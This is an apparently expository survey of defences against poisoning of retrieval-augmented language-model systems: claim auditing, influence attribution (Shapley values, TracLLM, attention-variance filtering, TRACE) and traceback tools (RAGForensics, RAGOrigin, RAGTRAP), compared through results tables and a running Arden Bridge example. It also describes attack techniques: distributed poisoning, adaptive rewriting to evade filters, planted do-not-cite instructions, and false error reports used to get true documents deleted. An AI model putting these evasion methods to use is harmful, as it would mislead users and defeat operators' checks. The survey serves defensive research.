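With one planted document, the auditor can reject the false year but not the true one. With two, both years have the same support, and the auditor rejects a claim only if its influence is almost total. With three, it can reject only the true year. A single page containing a genuine correction would look the same as the single planted document in the first row.

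Yu and colleagues tested the system on about 50 questions from each of five datasets, mostly with one planted document per question. The average attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 27.5% without a defence and 14.3% for the best alternative they tested. In a separate test, removing the auditor raised the rate from 6% to 41%. But the 2.1% average is much less certain than it looks, because a later run on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, used a different sample of 100 questions and gave a rate of 26.5%, against 2.0% in the main run.

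Part of the protection comes from poisoned documents that produce no claims for the auditor to check. Of the 151 poisoned documents retrieved per dataset on average, only 42 produced any claim cards. Yu and colleagues say this is partly intended, since the extractor is meant to extract only facts relevant to the question, but may also reflect failures to extract. They warn that a better extractor could let more poison through. The auditor rejected 86% of the poisoned claims it did receive.

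The system also refused to answer 40% of questions when nothing was poisoned, because the auditor and gate are cautious. The 86% rejection rate doesn't reflect these refusals. On Natural Questions, the system answered half of the questions and got 78% of those right, so it answered 39% of all questions correctly, compared with 66% for the undefended system. On SciFact, it answered 64% of all questions correctly, compared with 46% for the undefended system, so the audit can also improve accuracy.

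Attackers who planted several documents that supported one another did much better, as expected from the formula. About 70% of their claims passed the audit. Yu and colleagues also tested poison written as a correction, like D4 and D5, with five planted documents per question. For this test, the auditor also used what the model already knew to judge whether claims were plausible. The attack succeeded 26% of the time on SciFact, down from 62% without the defence, and never on Natural Questions.

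An operator can break a tie with evidence that the attacker doesn't control. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGShield, a system that tries to catch edits by insiders by comparing extracted claims with a registry of numbers drawn from several sources. A hospital could keep such a registry for doses. The check would work even if every retrieved document gave the same wrong figure, but only for facts in the registry.

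### Splitting the claim under examination

Fact-checking systems often split the claim they are checking into parts, whether or not they also split the evidence. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, tested whether this makes poisoning harder. In one example, the claim is that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant statements by supposed friends of Connery who confirm the letter. A system that splits the claim will also check what kind of source first published the story. The planted statements don't address that, and clean evidence shows that the story came from a satirical website.

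The study compared a simple system, which searches for the whole claim at once, with DEFAME and InFact, which break the claim into parts. For each claim, the researchers planted texts equal to 8% of the clean evidence, about 66 on average. They tested each system only on claims it had judged correctly before the attack. The generic attack was PoisonedRAG, and the tailored one planted evidence against the separate parts of the claim.

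| System | Success of the generic attack | Success of the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Splitting lowered the generic attack's success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points, but most of that advantage disappeared against the tailored attack. When planted texts equaled only 1% of the evidence, all of it disappeared, and the tailored attack succeeded on 46.0% of InFact's claims and 43.4% of the simple system's.

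The tailored texts were also harder to remove by clustering. At the 1% level, a clustering filter like TrustRAG's cut the generic attack's success on DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%, but cut the tailored attack's success only from 42.4% to 26.0%. He and colleagues think this is because texts written for different parts of a claim are less alike. Splitting the claim may still help a claim-level detector, since it can show which part of a verdict rests on doubtful evidence, but the study measured only the final verdicts.

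### Documents that mislead only together

All these checks assume that at least one document contains a false claim. Suppose the Arden Bridge opened in 1931, and the council rebuilt it in 1957 and held a ceremony. One document describes the ceremony, and another lists the bridge among the town's construction projects of 1957. Both are accurate, and neither mentions 1931. A model given both may answer that the bridge opened in 1957. An NLI model should classify both as neutral relative to D1, because a bridge can open in one year and have a ceremony in another.

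An attacker can create this situation deliberately. In the preprint *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread support for a false answer over five short documents that each look plausible. They tested all 108 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three sizes of retrieved set (two, three or five documents), two generators and three database arrangements: a single poisoned database, a poisoned one beside a clean copy, and two poisoned ones.

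In a regression across these configurations, fetching five documents instead of two raised the attack's success rate by about 8 percentage points, because more of the planted pieces reached the generator together. Adding a clean database lowered the rate by about 8 points, and also poisoning that database raised it by 11. These are averages, and each effect varied with the dataset, retriever and model.

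Pereira and colleagues measured how visible the poison was by scoring every sentence from 0 to 100 for signs such as stating the false answer, issuing instructions or claiming authority. Most of the text in the distributed documents was labelled normal, while direct poisoning produced many more segments labelled as poisoned. This supports their conclusion that inspecting documents one at a time is a weak defence, but the measure partly guarantees the result. A sentence can get up to 80 points for stating the false answer in connection with the question, and the distributed attack is designed to state it less openly. An operator also couldn't use the score as a detector, because it requires both the correct answer and the attacker's answer as inputs, and it doesn't show how often a detector would miss poisoned documents.

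*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, did test filters that an operator could run. Its attack splits the false answer between two documents so that neither states it. The paper compares this attack with PoisonedRAG, also limited to two planted documents among ten retrieved. The table shows the bypass rate on Natural Questions, which is the share of successful attacks that still worked with the filter in place.

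| Filter | What it looks for | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVFilter | Unusual attention to a document | 51.6% | 90.4% |
| FilterRAG | Unusually dense keywords | 10.4% | 53.4% |
| MIS | Contradictions between documents | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| RAGForensics | Text that a language model judges malicious | 18.9% | 54.5% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of suspiciously similar documents | 0.3% | 32.8% |

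Four of the five filters did far worse when the answer was divided. Some of that gap comes from the test, because the InceptionRAG attacker could query the system and adjust the text, while PoisonedRAG's texts stayed fixed. The exception was the contradiction filter, which let through most attacks of both kinds. Its two rates were also within two points of each other on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, so its weakness is not specific to distributed poison. The retrieved set probably often contains two planted documents that agree and only one clean document with the right answer, so contradictions alone favour the wrong answer.

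Processing the documents separately works better against this attack. Zhang and colleagues had the model answer from each document alone, then took the majority answer, which lowered the attack success rate across datasets and models. But accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions dropped markedly, because those questions require combining facts from more than one document, which this defence prevents. Cordon-MAS has the same limitation because its extractor reads documents one at a time. It answered only 40% of clean HotpotQA questions, its lowest figure on any dataset.

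### Locating poison when every document is true

In the example of the 1957 ceremony, the documents contain no false sentence for a checker to find. The checker could instead test the answer against each document and find that no single document says the bridge opened in 1957. If the answer is wrong, the error therefore arose in the step from the documents to the answer. The test doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since a correct answer to a HotpotQA question would often fail it too.

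A detector could also flag a group of documents, most naturally the smallest group that produces the wrong answer and stops producing it when any one member is missing. Here that would be the page about the ceremony and the list of construction projects. The number of groups to check grows quickly with group size, since ten retrieved documents contain 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The usual error rates also need to be redefined, because a detector that flags only one of the two pages has missed half of the poisoned documents, even though removing that page would be enough to correct the answer.

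The two pages are poisoned only if someone put them there to mislead. A local historian could have written both, word for word, in good faith. An operator who can't tell which is the case would do better to add a document than to delete true pages. A document saying that the bridge opened in 1931 and reopened in 1957 would correct the answer.

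## Measuring which document drove the answer

An influence test measures how much each retrieved document contributed to the system's answer, which comparing documents or claims with one another does not take into account. If the answer is that the Arden Bridge opened in 1957, the test checks which documents, if removed, would have changed that date. An attacker may be able to disguise a poisoned document's wording but should find it much harder to hide its effect, because poison is useless unless it changes the answer. Influence tests can also find documents that mislead only in combination, like the two accurate pages about the 1957 ceremony.

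### Removing documents and averaging over subsets

Let v(S) be the probability that the model gives the answer in question when it receives only the documents in the set S. The simplest influence test, leave-one-out, measures how far this probability drops when one document is missing from the full retrieved set N:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

Another simple test gives the model document i alone and uses v({i}) as the score. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, combine many such tests. To compute them, put the documents in a random order, add them to the prompt one at a time and record how much v rises when document i arrives. The average rise over all possible orders is the document's Shapley value:

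φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of documents and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

Suppose the system outputs 1957 if and only if it receives D4 or D5. Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives all five documents a score of zero and fails to flag either poisoned one. When the documents are added in a random order, whichever of D4 and D5 comes first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the other three documents have zero.

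The scores change if the model treats the documents differently.

| When the model says 1957 | D4 and D5: leave-one-out | D4 and D5: alone | D4 and D5: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it receives either D4 or D5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only if it receives both | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| If at least as many documents give 1957 as 1931 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Only the Shapley value is above zero in every case, but it can't distinguish a model that needs only one of the two documents from one that needs both. This matters because an operator would have to remove both documents in the first case and only one in the second. If the model counts documents on each side, D1 and D2 get Shapley values of −1/6 because they shift the answer towards 1931.

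Tests of influence methods can easily leave out repeated evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which studies long documents with charts and page images, examined a benchmark whose builders found the evidence for each question by masking one page element at a time and filtered out ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared in one place, but only 11 of the 30 whose answer also appeared elsewhere. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark even if it is rarely tested on a pair like D4 and D5.

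Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the exact calculation uses every subset of the documents. Five documents have 32 subsets, ten have 1,024 and fifty have about 10¹⁵. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. For larger sets, researchers sample a few random orderings of the documents, which gives a less accurate estimate.

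### TracLLM

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025; peer-reviewed) reduces the computation by scoring groups of documents before individual ones. The operator chooses K, the number of documents to name, and the search has four steps.

1. Split the retrieved documents in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group, for example with its Shapley value, treating the group as if it were one document.
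3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve every group that still contains more than one document and return to step 2. Stop when each of the K remaining groups is a single document.

With 50 documents and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of six or seven documents. It takes about four rounds and scores at most ten groups in each.

TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the rises in v, instead of the rises across all the random orders. D4 raises v by 1 in half of the orders and by 0 in the others, so its score becomes 1 instead of 1/2. The final version scores each document in three ways (by leave-one-out, on its own, and with Shapley values) and takes the highest score.

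Wang and colleagues tested the method on PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts and 50 retrieved texts per question. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each method had to select five texts, so random guessing would find about 10% of the planted ones.

| Method | Planted texts found: Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 19–33 |
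| Each text alone | 87% | 77% | 76% | about 2 |
| Shapley, 10 random orders | 82% | 75% | 72% | 108–152 |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 89% | 78% | 76% | 206–304 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 79% | 96–144 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one planted text leaves four others in place, as in the Arden Bridge example. TracLLM's miss rate was between 11% and 21%, but giving the model each text alone was almost as good and took at most about a fiftieth of the time. This simpler test works well on PoisonedRAG because each planted text is enough to produce the false answer.

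TracLLM's extra computation helps more in other cases. When the attacker planted only one text, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the simpler test. In another experiment, with GPT-4o-mini, two planted texts produced the false answer only in combination. TracLLM found 91% of these texts, while testing each text alone found 36%.

The method always flags K documents, so it cannot report that a set is clean. With one planted text and K = 5, it flags at least four clean texts. On a question with no planted texts, it would flag five of the 50, a false-positive rate of 10%. Wang and colleagues intend it for answers that someone has already found to be wrong, where flagging some clean texts is less of a problem. In their tests, removing the flagged texts reversed most of the attack's effect. With three planted texts per question on Natural Questions, the attack success rate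 fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer without an attack.

They also prove that the search always finds the responsible documents if K is large enough and either any one of those documents is enough to produce the answer or all of them are necessary. They conclude that an attacker will struggle to write texts that change the answer and still evade the search. Their experiments support this for the attacks they tested, but the proof doesn't cover a model that counts the documents on each side, and real models probably don't fit any of these three cases exactly.

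An operator could also ask a language model which documents led to the answer. GPT-4o found 88% of the planted texts on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 78% on MS-MARCO, about as good as TracLLM or better. But when each planted text included an instruction not to cite it, the figures fell to 50%, 55% and 37%. Tests that remove documents and observe the result don't depend on which documents the model cites.

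### The attention-variance filter

The attention weights behind D-SCAN's set-level alarm can also point to a document. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, another peer-reviewed paper, propose a filter that removes passages with unusually high attention. For each retrieved passage t, it calculates

score(t) = 100 × a_t / (a₁ + … + a_k),

where a_t is the total attention from the words of the answer to passage t, averaged over all the model's layers. Some versions count only the five or ten tokens with the most attention in each passage, so that long passages don't score higher just because they are long.

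If attention is spread evenly over ten passages, each scores 10 and the variance of the scores is zero. The filter removes the highest-scoring passage if the variance is above 26.2, a threshold that Choudhary and colleagues calculated from clean sets as the mean plus one standard deviation. If one passage scores 20 and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is about 11 and the filter removes nothing. If that passage scores 30, the variance is about 44 and the filter removes it. After each removal, the filter recalculates the scores and checks again, until the variance is no longer above the threshold or it has removed as many passages as the operator thinks an attacker could have planted.

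Choudhary and colleagues state the conditions under which they expect this to work:

- Poisoned passages are a minority of the retrieved set.
- The clean passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The operator can read the attention weights, either from the model itself or from an open model used as a substitute.
- The attacker wants to change what the answer says, and not, for example, its style.

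They add that when correct and false evidence are evenly split, as in the Arden Bridge documents, no defence of this kind can resolve the conflict without outside information.

The tests used 100 questions from each dataset, with ten passages per question, one of them poisoned. The operator's limit was also one passage, so the filter had the correct number of poisoned passages in advance. With Mistral-7B and Llama 2, two small and fairly old models, the filter removed the poisoned passage in an average of 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence. The average was 94% for planted instructions and 78% for PoisonedRAG's false statements.

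Choudhary and colleagues also used the same scores to test whether a retrieved set was poisoned. They compared a clean and a poisoned version of each set, and the poisoned version had the higher variance in 83% of cases with these two models. Guessing would be right half the time on that task but only one time in ten at picking the poisoned passage. In these tests, identifying the passage was no harder than detecting that the set was poisoned. With a single planted passage, unusually concentrated attention usually falls on it, while clean sets vary considerably in how evenly the model spreads its attention.

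The filter removed at least one passage from 24% of clean sets on average, ranging from 9% to 36% depending on the model and dataset. If it removes one passage in ten each time, it removes only about 2.4% of clean passages overall. Accuracy on clean questions fell by an average of 4 to 6 percentage points. The filter is therefore fairly safe when the clean passages repeat one another, but much less safe when only one of them has the answer.

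Length may have helped the filter slightly with the PoisonedRAG passages, which repeated their text and were about twice as long as clean ones. The filter caught 81% of them when it counted every token and 74% when it counted only five tokens per passage. Length can't explain the whole result, because the passages with planted instructions were about as long as clean ones on two of the three datasets and shorter on the third.

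The filter did less well against CorruptRAG, whose texts resemble D4. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news, the attack success rate fell from 63% to between 15% and 39%, depending on how many tokens the filter counted. In the InceptionRAG experiments, about half of the successful PoisonedRAG attacks with two planted documents still worked with the filter in place.

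Choudhary and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who rewrites a successful poisoned passage to spread the attention more evenly while still producing the false answer. This attacker could see the model, the question and all the other retrieved passages. Success rates ranged from 10% to 35% across two models, three datasets and two ways of searching for the new text, and averaged 22%. Each rate comes from only 20 questions, so 35% means seven successes. The researchers preferred questions on which the original attack had already worked, which makes the test harder for the defence than a random sample.

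The search took up to five hours per question, and few attackers would know exactly which other passages the retriever will fetch. For now, this makes the attack impractical on a large scale. It is more feasible against a single valuable question, particularly for an insider who can run the same retriever and model.

### TRACE

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, a preprint, describe TRACE, which looks for an answer that has a strong influence in several documents at once. It measures influence with gradients. For a token with embedding xᵢ in a document of n tokens,

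Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂,

where the gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ. This is how strongly the probability of an output y responds to a small change in that token. Gradients can be very noisy in a long prompt. In the TracLLM comparison, a simple gradient method found 11% of the planted texts on Natural Questions, hardly better than guessing. TRACE reduces this problem by processing each document separately and requiring the same words to recur.

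In **Phase 1**, TRACE sets y to the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". It finds the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It then joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that appear in at least a₁ documents.

In **Phase 2**, TRACE sets y to each remaining phrase in turn and finds the three most influential tokens in each document. If a token from the phrase is among these three in at least a₂ documents, TRACE raises an alarm and reports that token as part of the suspected answer.

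TRACE flags the set of documents as a whole and gives a suspected answer, which the operator can then search for in the documents. For the Arden Bridge, 1957 appears in only two documents, so TRACE would miss it if either threshold were above two. With both thresholds at two, the 1931 in D1 and D2 could raise the alarm as easily as the 1957 in D4 and D5.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG attacks, using small open models and questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Their standard test uses PoisonedRAG's usual setup, in which few or none of the retrieved documents are clean. They also tested retrieved sets with fewer planted documents.

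| Thresholds a₁ and a₂ | Planted documents among five | TRACE raises an alarm | TRACE names the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 88% | 81% |
| 4 and 3 | 3 | 23% | 9% |
| 4 and 3 | 1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 4 and 3 | 0 | 13% | not applicable |
| 3 and 2 | 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 68% | 8% |

With one planted document and the stricter thresholds, TRACE raised an alarm no more often than it did on clean sets. Lower thresholds increased the detection rate to 68%, but TRACE identified the attacker's answer in only 8% of cases, so other words must have caused most of those alarms. Chen and colleagues say that isolated planted documents are outside the method's tested scope. They add that planting fewer documents also weakens the attack, although CorruptRAG needs only one.

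The paper's best detection and false-positive rates come from different thresholds. With thresholds of 3 and 2, TRACE detected over 90% of poisoned sets for nearly all models, and its false-positive rate was below 10% with thresholds of 4 and 4. Raising a threshold can only reduce alarms, so TRACE can't detect more than the 88% in the table at 4 and 4, and its false-positive rate can't be below 13% at 3 and 2.

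The thresholds also need adjusting when the retriever fetches more documents. At thresholds of 4 and 3, the false-positive rate rose from 13% with five documents to 58% with ten and 85% with twenty, because more documents give harmless words more chances to recur.

### Access and running time

Some of these methods need only the model's answers, while others need access to its internal calculations, so they suit different operators. The times below come from different hardware and different numbers of documents, so they are only roughly comparable.

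| Method | What the operator needs | Work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Each document alone | The probability of the answer, or the text of repeated answers | About 2 seconds for 50 documents |
| Leave-one-out | The same | 19–33 seconds for 50 documents |
| TracLLM | The same | 96–144 seconds for 50 documents |
| Attention-variance filter | Attention weights | Two or three runs of the model for ten passages, if it can remove only one |
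| TRACE | The model's weights, to compute gradients | 1–9 seconds for five documents, about 50 seconds for twenty |

An operator who uses a closed model usually can't see its attention weights, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B's weights when they tested GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG's success rate on RealtimeQA still fell from 27% to about 10%. TracLLM can replace the probability of an answer with a measure of how much wording the old and new answers share. With GPT-4o-mini, this version found 90% of planted instructions.

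TracLLM is too slow to check every answer before users see it. On documents averaging 18,000 words, it took about 11 minutes per question, compared with over an hour for sampling Shapley values directly. The attention filter and TRACE are fast enough to check some or all answers in time.

### Influential documents that are true

A correct document can affect the answer as much as a poisoned one. Suppose D1 is the only retrieved document that gives a year for the Arden Bridge, and the system correctly answers 1931. If the model can't produce that date without D1, then D1 gets the highest possible leave-one-out score and a Shapley value of 1. A poisoned document giving 1957 would get the same scores if it were the only retrieved document with a year.

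v depends only on what the model answers when it receives each subset of documents, not on whether those answers are true. If the bridge really opened in 1957, D4 and D5 would still have Shapley values of 1/2. *MaxShapley* (2025), which uses similar scores to credit web sources for the answers they support, states that its scores explain the answer the system displayed, not the reference answer.

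The attention filter has the same difficulty. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that if very few clean passages contain the correct answer, those passages may attract high attention and the filter may remove them. Many subjects in a specialised collection may have only one document each, so the filter is likely to make this error more often there than with the web searches used in most of their tests.

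TRACE can flag clean documents as a coordinated attack because they agree with each other. On clean sets, its false-positive rate was 13.24% with thresholds of 4 and 3, and 7.68% with the stricter thresholds of 4 and 4. TRACE named the correct answer as the suspected poison in about 40% of the false alarms at the looser setting and about 47% at the stricter one, because the documents agreed on that answer.

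Chen and colleagues then selected 17 clean sets in which at least three passages directly supported the correct answer. They ran TRACE on each set with three models, and it raised an alarm in 20 of the 51 checks (39%). In 16 of those 20, it named the correct answer. Seventeen sets are too few for a precise rate, but 39% is three times the rate for ordinary clean sets (13%). Chen and colleagues accept that TRACE can't establish whether an agreement is honest or malicious.

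An operator can learn a little more by removing the influential documents together and checking the new answer. If the system then has no answer, those documents were its only sources. This is normal for a correct but obscure fact, but an attacker could also have chosen a subject that nobody else covers. If the answer changes, for example from 1957 to 1931, the remaining documents support a rival answer, and the operator should investigate the conflict. Removing a genuine correction would cause the same change, so the change alone doesn't prove that the removed documents were poisoned.

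Influence scores are more useful for choosing which documents to examine than for deciding whether they are poisoned. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention to find the most influential texts in a long prompt before a separate detector looks for planted instructions, and reports that this improves detection. The same order makes sense for false statements, provided the second check uses evidence from outside the retrieved set. For the Arden Bridge, the operator would use an influence test to identify D4 and D5, and could then check the council minutes to determine whether the correction in those documents is genuine.

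## Tracing poison after a reported error and using records of origin

Suppose a user who has seen the date on the Arden Bridge's plaque reports that the answer 1957 is wrong. The documents still conflict two against two, but the operator now knows to suspect every document that supports 1957, which the conflict alone couldn't show. Researchers call the search that follows traceback or forensics. With or without a report, an operator can also check records of who supplied each document.

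### RAGForensics

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a peer-reviewed method that works in a loop. It needs the question, the wrong answer, and the ability to query the retriever and a language model.

1. Retrieve the top K documents for the question, leaving out any that the loop has already flagged.
2. Show a language model the question, the reported answer and one document at a time, and ask whether the document tries to induce that answer.
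3. Flag every document for which the model answers yes.
4. Repeat until K documents have passed.

The repetition matters because an attacker may have planted more than K texts, and removing the top five would only promote the next five. Formally, the aim is to choose a set P of documents to remove from the collection D so as to minimise

(1/n) Σ 1[answer(qᵢ, D without P) matches tᵢ],

where q₁ to qₙ are the reported questions, tᵢ is the wrong answer to qᵢ, and the bracketed term is 1 if the new answer matches the wrong one and 0 otherwise. The formula has no penalty for removing clean documents, so emptying the collection would usually satisfy it. In practice, the judging step limits the damage.

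The prompt instructs the judge to use no other knowledge and to ignore whether the reported answer is correct. The judge therefore doesn't need the bridge's opening date, so the method can be used for obscure facts. But it can establish only that a document supports the reported answer, not that the answer is false or that someone planted the document.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three datasets and three attacks. The attacks were the two versions of PoisonedRAG and one that plants instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five planted texts per question, miss rates ranged from 0% to 3.2% and false-positive rates from 0.4% to 2.7%. In the MIRAGE experiments, a model also called GPT-4o-mini caught only about 1% of PoisonedRAG's documents when judging them without a report. The prompts and document collections differed, but most of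 the gap probably comes from telling the judge which answer to look for.

Simpler ways of using the same error report did worse. Asking the generator which texts it had used missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG documents. Matching keywords between each text and the wrong answer wrongly flagged 29% to 49% of the clean texts, presumably because clean texts on the same subject share many words with that answer.

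Attackers who knew about the judge gained little. Some added a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer, and others put the correct answer into the poisoned text. The miss rate and the false-positive rate stayed below 5% in both cases.

These tests contain few clean documents that support the wrong answer, because the attacker normally invents that answer. If a page on an honest website had copied the wrong year from an old guidebook, the judge would flag that page along with the planted ones. The operator may be happy to remove the page, but shouldn't accuse its owner of an attack.

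Removing the flagged texts also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell to zero, but the system answered only 52% to 56% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues add a short text containing the right answer and a marker, and instruct the model to prefer text with that marker. This raised accuracy to between 96% and 100% across the three datasets. However, the operator must first find the right answer, and an attacker who learned the marker could use it too.

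### RAGOrigin

The same research group later developed RAGOrigin, which replaces the judge's verdict with a numerical score. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, begin by deciding how many documents to examine. They rank the whole collection by similarity to the question and divide it into batches of K. The system answers the question from each batch in turn, and the search stops after batch i when

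Σ mⱼ = i/2,

where the sum runs over the first i batches and mⱼ is 1 if batch j reproduces the reported answer. If five planted texts fill the first batch, that batch reproduces the answer, the second doesn't, and the search stops with ten candidates. If 40 planted texts fill eight batches, it continues through eight more and stops with 80.

Each candidate u then gets three scores.

- **Similarity to the question**, ES(u), is the retriever's own measure.
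- **Fit with the question**, SC(u), is the average log probability that a small language model gives to the words of the question after reading u.
- **Support for the wrong answer**, GC(u), is the average log probability that the same model gives to the words of the reported answer after reading u and the question.

The last score is close to the influence test that gives the model each document alone. RAGOrigin rescales each score by subtracting its average over the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z-scores. The responsibility score is

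RS(u) = (z_ES(u) + z_SC(u) + z_GC(u)) / 3.

K-means then divides the candidates into two clusters by this score, and RAGOrigin flags the cluster with the higher average, so the operator doesn't have to choose a threshold.

The table gives the results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where the researchers collected 100 wrong answers for each attack. Five of the attacks make the system give a particular false answer, and the other four (Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison) make it refuse to answer.

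| Attacks | RAGForensics: missed | RAGForensics: wrongly flagged | RAGOrigin: missed | RAGOrigin: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that push a false answer | 0–1% | 2–6% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Four that cause a refusal | 54–87% | 0–4% | 0% | 0–3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute RAGForensics's failure on refusals to instructions in the poisoned texts, which caused the judge model to make mistakes. RAGOrigin never asks a model to judge the document. When an attacker wrote instructions aimed at its scoring prompt, the support score fell but the two other scores stayed high, and the method still caught all the poisoned texts. The difference matters because refusals may make up a large share of the reported errors.

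RAGOrigin also detected poison despite other attempts to evade it, including attaching a relevant clean passage to the poison, attaching poison written for another question, and adding text chosen to lower the scores. On Natural Questions, it missed almost no poisoned texts in these tests and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean candidates. In an attack where planted texts mislead the model only together, it missed at most 2% of them across five datasets.

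Widening the search was essential. When RAGOrigin scored only the five retrieved documents, it missed up to 80% of the poisoned ones in some attacks, because often all five were poisoned and K-means has to put at least one of them in the "clean" cluster.

These tests hardly examine a weakness that appears when clean documents match the question as well as the poisoned ones do. In an invented example, the candidates are the five Arden Bridge documents and five about other bridges. All five Arden documents get a z-score of 1 for both similarity and fit with the question, and the others get −1 for both. Only D4 and D5 support 1957, so they get 2 for support and the other eight get −0.5.

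| Documents | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| D4 and D5 (1957) | (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 |
| D1, D2 and D3 | (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.50 |
| Pages about other bridges | (−1 − 1 − 0.5)/3 = −0.83 |

The two tightest clusters separate the Arden Bridge documents from the other pages, so RAGOrigin would flag all five Arden Bridge documents, including the two that give the right year. In the standard tests, the attacker planted as many texts as the retriever fetched, and most of those texts were written around the question. The clean candidates were mainly lower-ranked pages, which made them easier to separate from the planted texts. An operator whose reports usually involve one or two planted documents should therefore check each flagged document for the reported answer.

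### What tracing takes to run

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs. It took an average of at most 2.17 seconds per wrong answer for any attack and dataset, and cost no more than $0.0004 in GPT-4o-mini fees. They found RAGForensics similar in time and cost.

In the workshop paper *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz re-ran both methods on a single consumer graphics card with a small open model. They used 1,000 passages, half of them planted, from the RAGOrigin researchers' PoisonedRAG data.

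| Method | Poisoned passages missed | Clean passages wrongly flagged | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 4% | 13% | 1.7 seconds |
| RAGOrigin | under 0.5% | 1% | 0.06 seconds |

This independently confirms part of the original results, though for only one attack and one dataset. RAGForensics depends more on the quality of its judge, and an operator who deletes everything it flags would lose one clean passage in eight, which is a lot. Both methods are fast enough for an investigation, since they run only after a complaint.

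### Mistaken and malicious reports

RAGOrigin can work from inexact error reports. Its error rates stayed at 4% or below when users asked a reworded question, reported the wrong answer in their own words, or received a partly correct response. The rates also hardly changed when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question between the error and the investigation.

However, users may honestly report errors that no document caused. The RAGOrigin paper suggests asking the language model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the mistake probably comes from its training. This check identified 97% of the errors collected for the paper from systems without poison. The figure doesn't show how often the check would wrongly dismiss a real attack, which could happen if the attacker chose a false answer that the model would give even without the documents.

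RAGForensics does the corresponding check after the search. The operator removes the flagged documents and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, the operator concludes that there was no attack, but a single missed poisoned document could also keep the answer the same. Neither check distinguishes a poisoned document from a page that is unintentionally out of date, because removing either one changes the model's answer.

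False reports are more dangerous because an attacker could use them to get true documents deleted without planting anything. Suppose an attacker reports that 1931 is the wrong year. The judge in RAGForensics doesn't consider which answer is true, so it would flag D1 and D2 as reliably as it flagged D4 and D5 after the honest report.

The checks for model errors offer some protection against false reports about famous facts. If someone reports that Paris is not the capital of France, the model still answers Paris without any documents, so the operator can dismiss the report. The model has no answer of its own about the Arden Bridge, so removing D1 and D2 changes its answer and seems to confirm an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is open to false reports and recommend that a person verify them. For an obscure fact, this means finding a source outside the collection before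 deleting anything.

Both methods also need a wrong answer to work from. They don't cover attacks meant to produce varied, random errors, and they can't help with a false year that nobody questions.

### RAGTRAP's signed records

Tracing by content finds the documents behind one wrong answer, but the same attacker may have planted others for questions that nobody has asked yet. Kapelinski and Kreutz built RAGTRAP to find these through records of origin. When a passage enters the collection, the system stores a record with the following fields:

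- the web address the passage came from, and the identity of the party that supplied it
- a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the passage changes
- the results of any detectors that checked the passage, and the time it arrived
- a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can use to confirm that nobody has altered the record.

Two indexes make the records searchable. One maps a passage's hash to its source, and the other maps a source to every passage it supplied. After the report about 1957, the operator could look up D4, find the website that supplied it, investigate, and revoke that source. Revoking a source deletes all its passages and blocks new ones.

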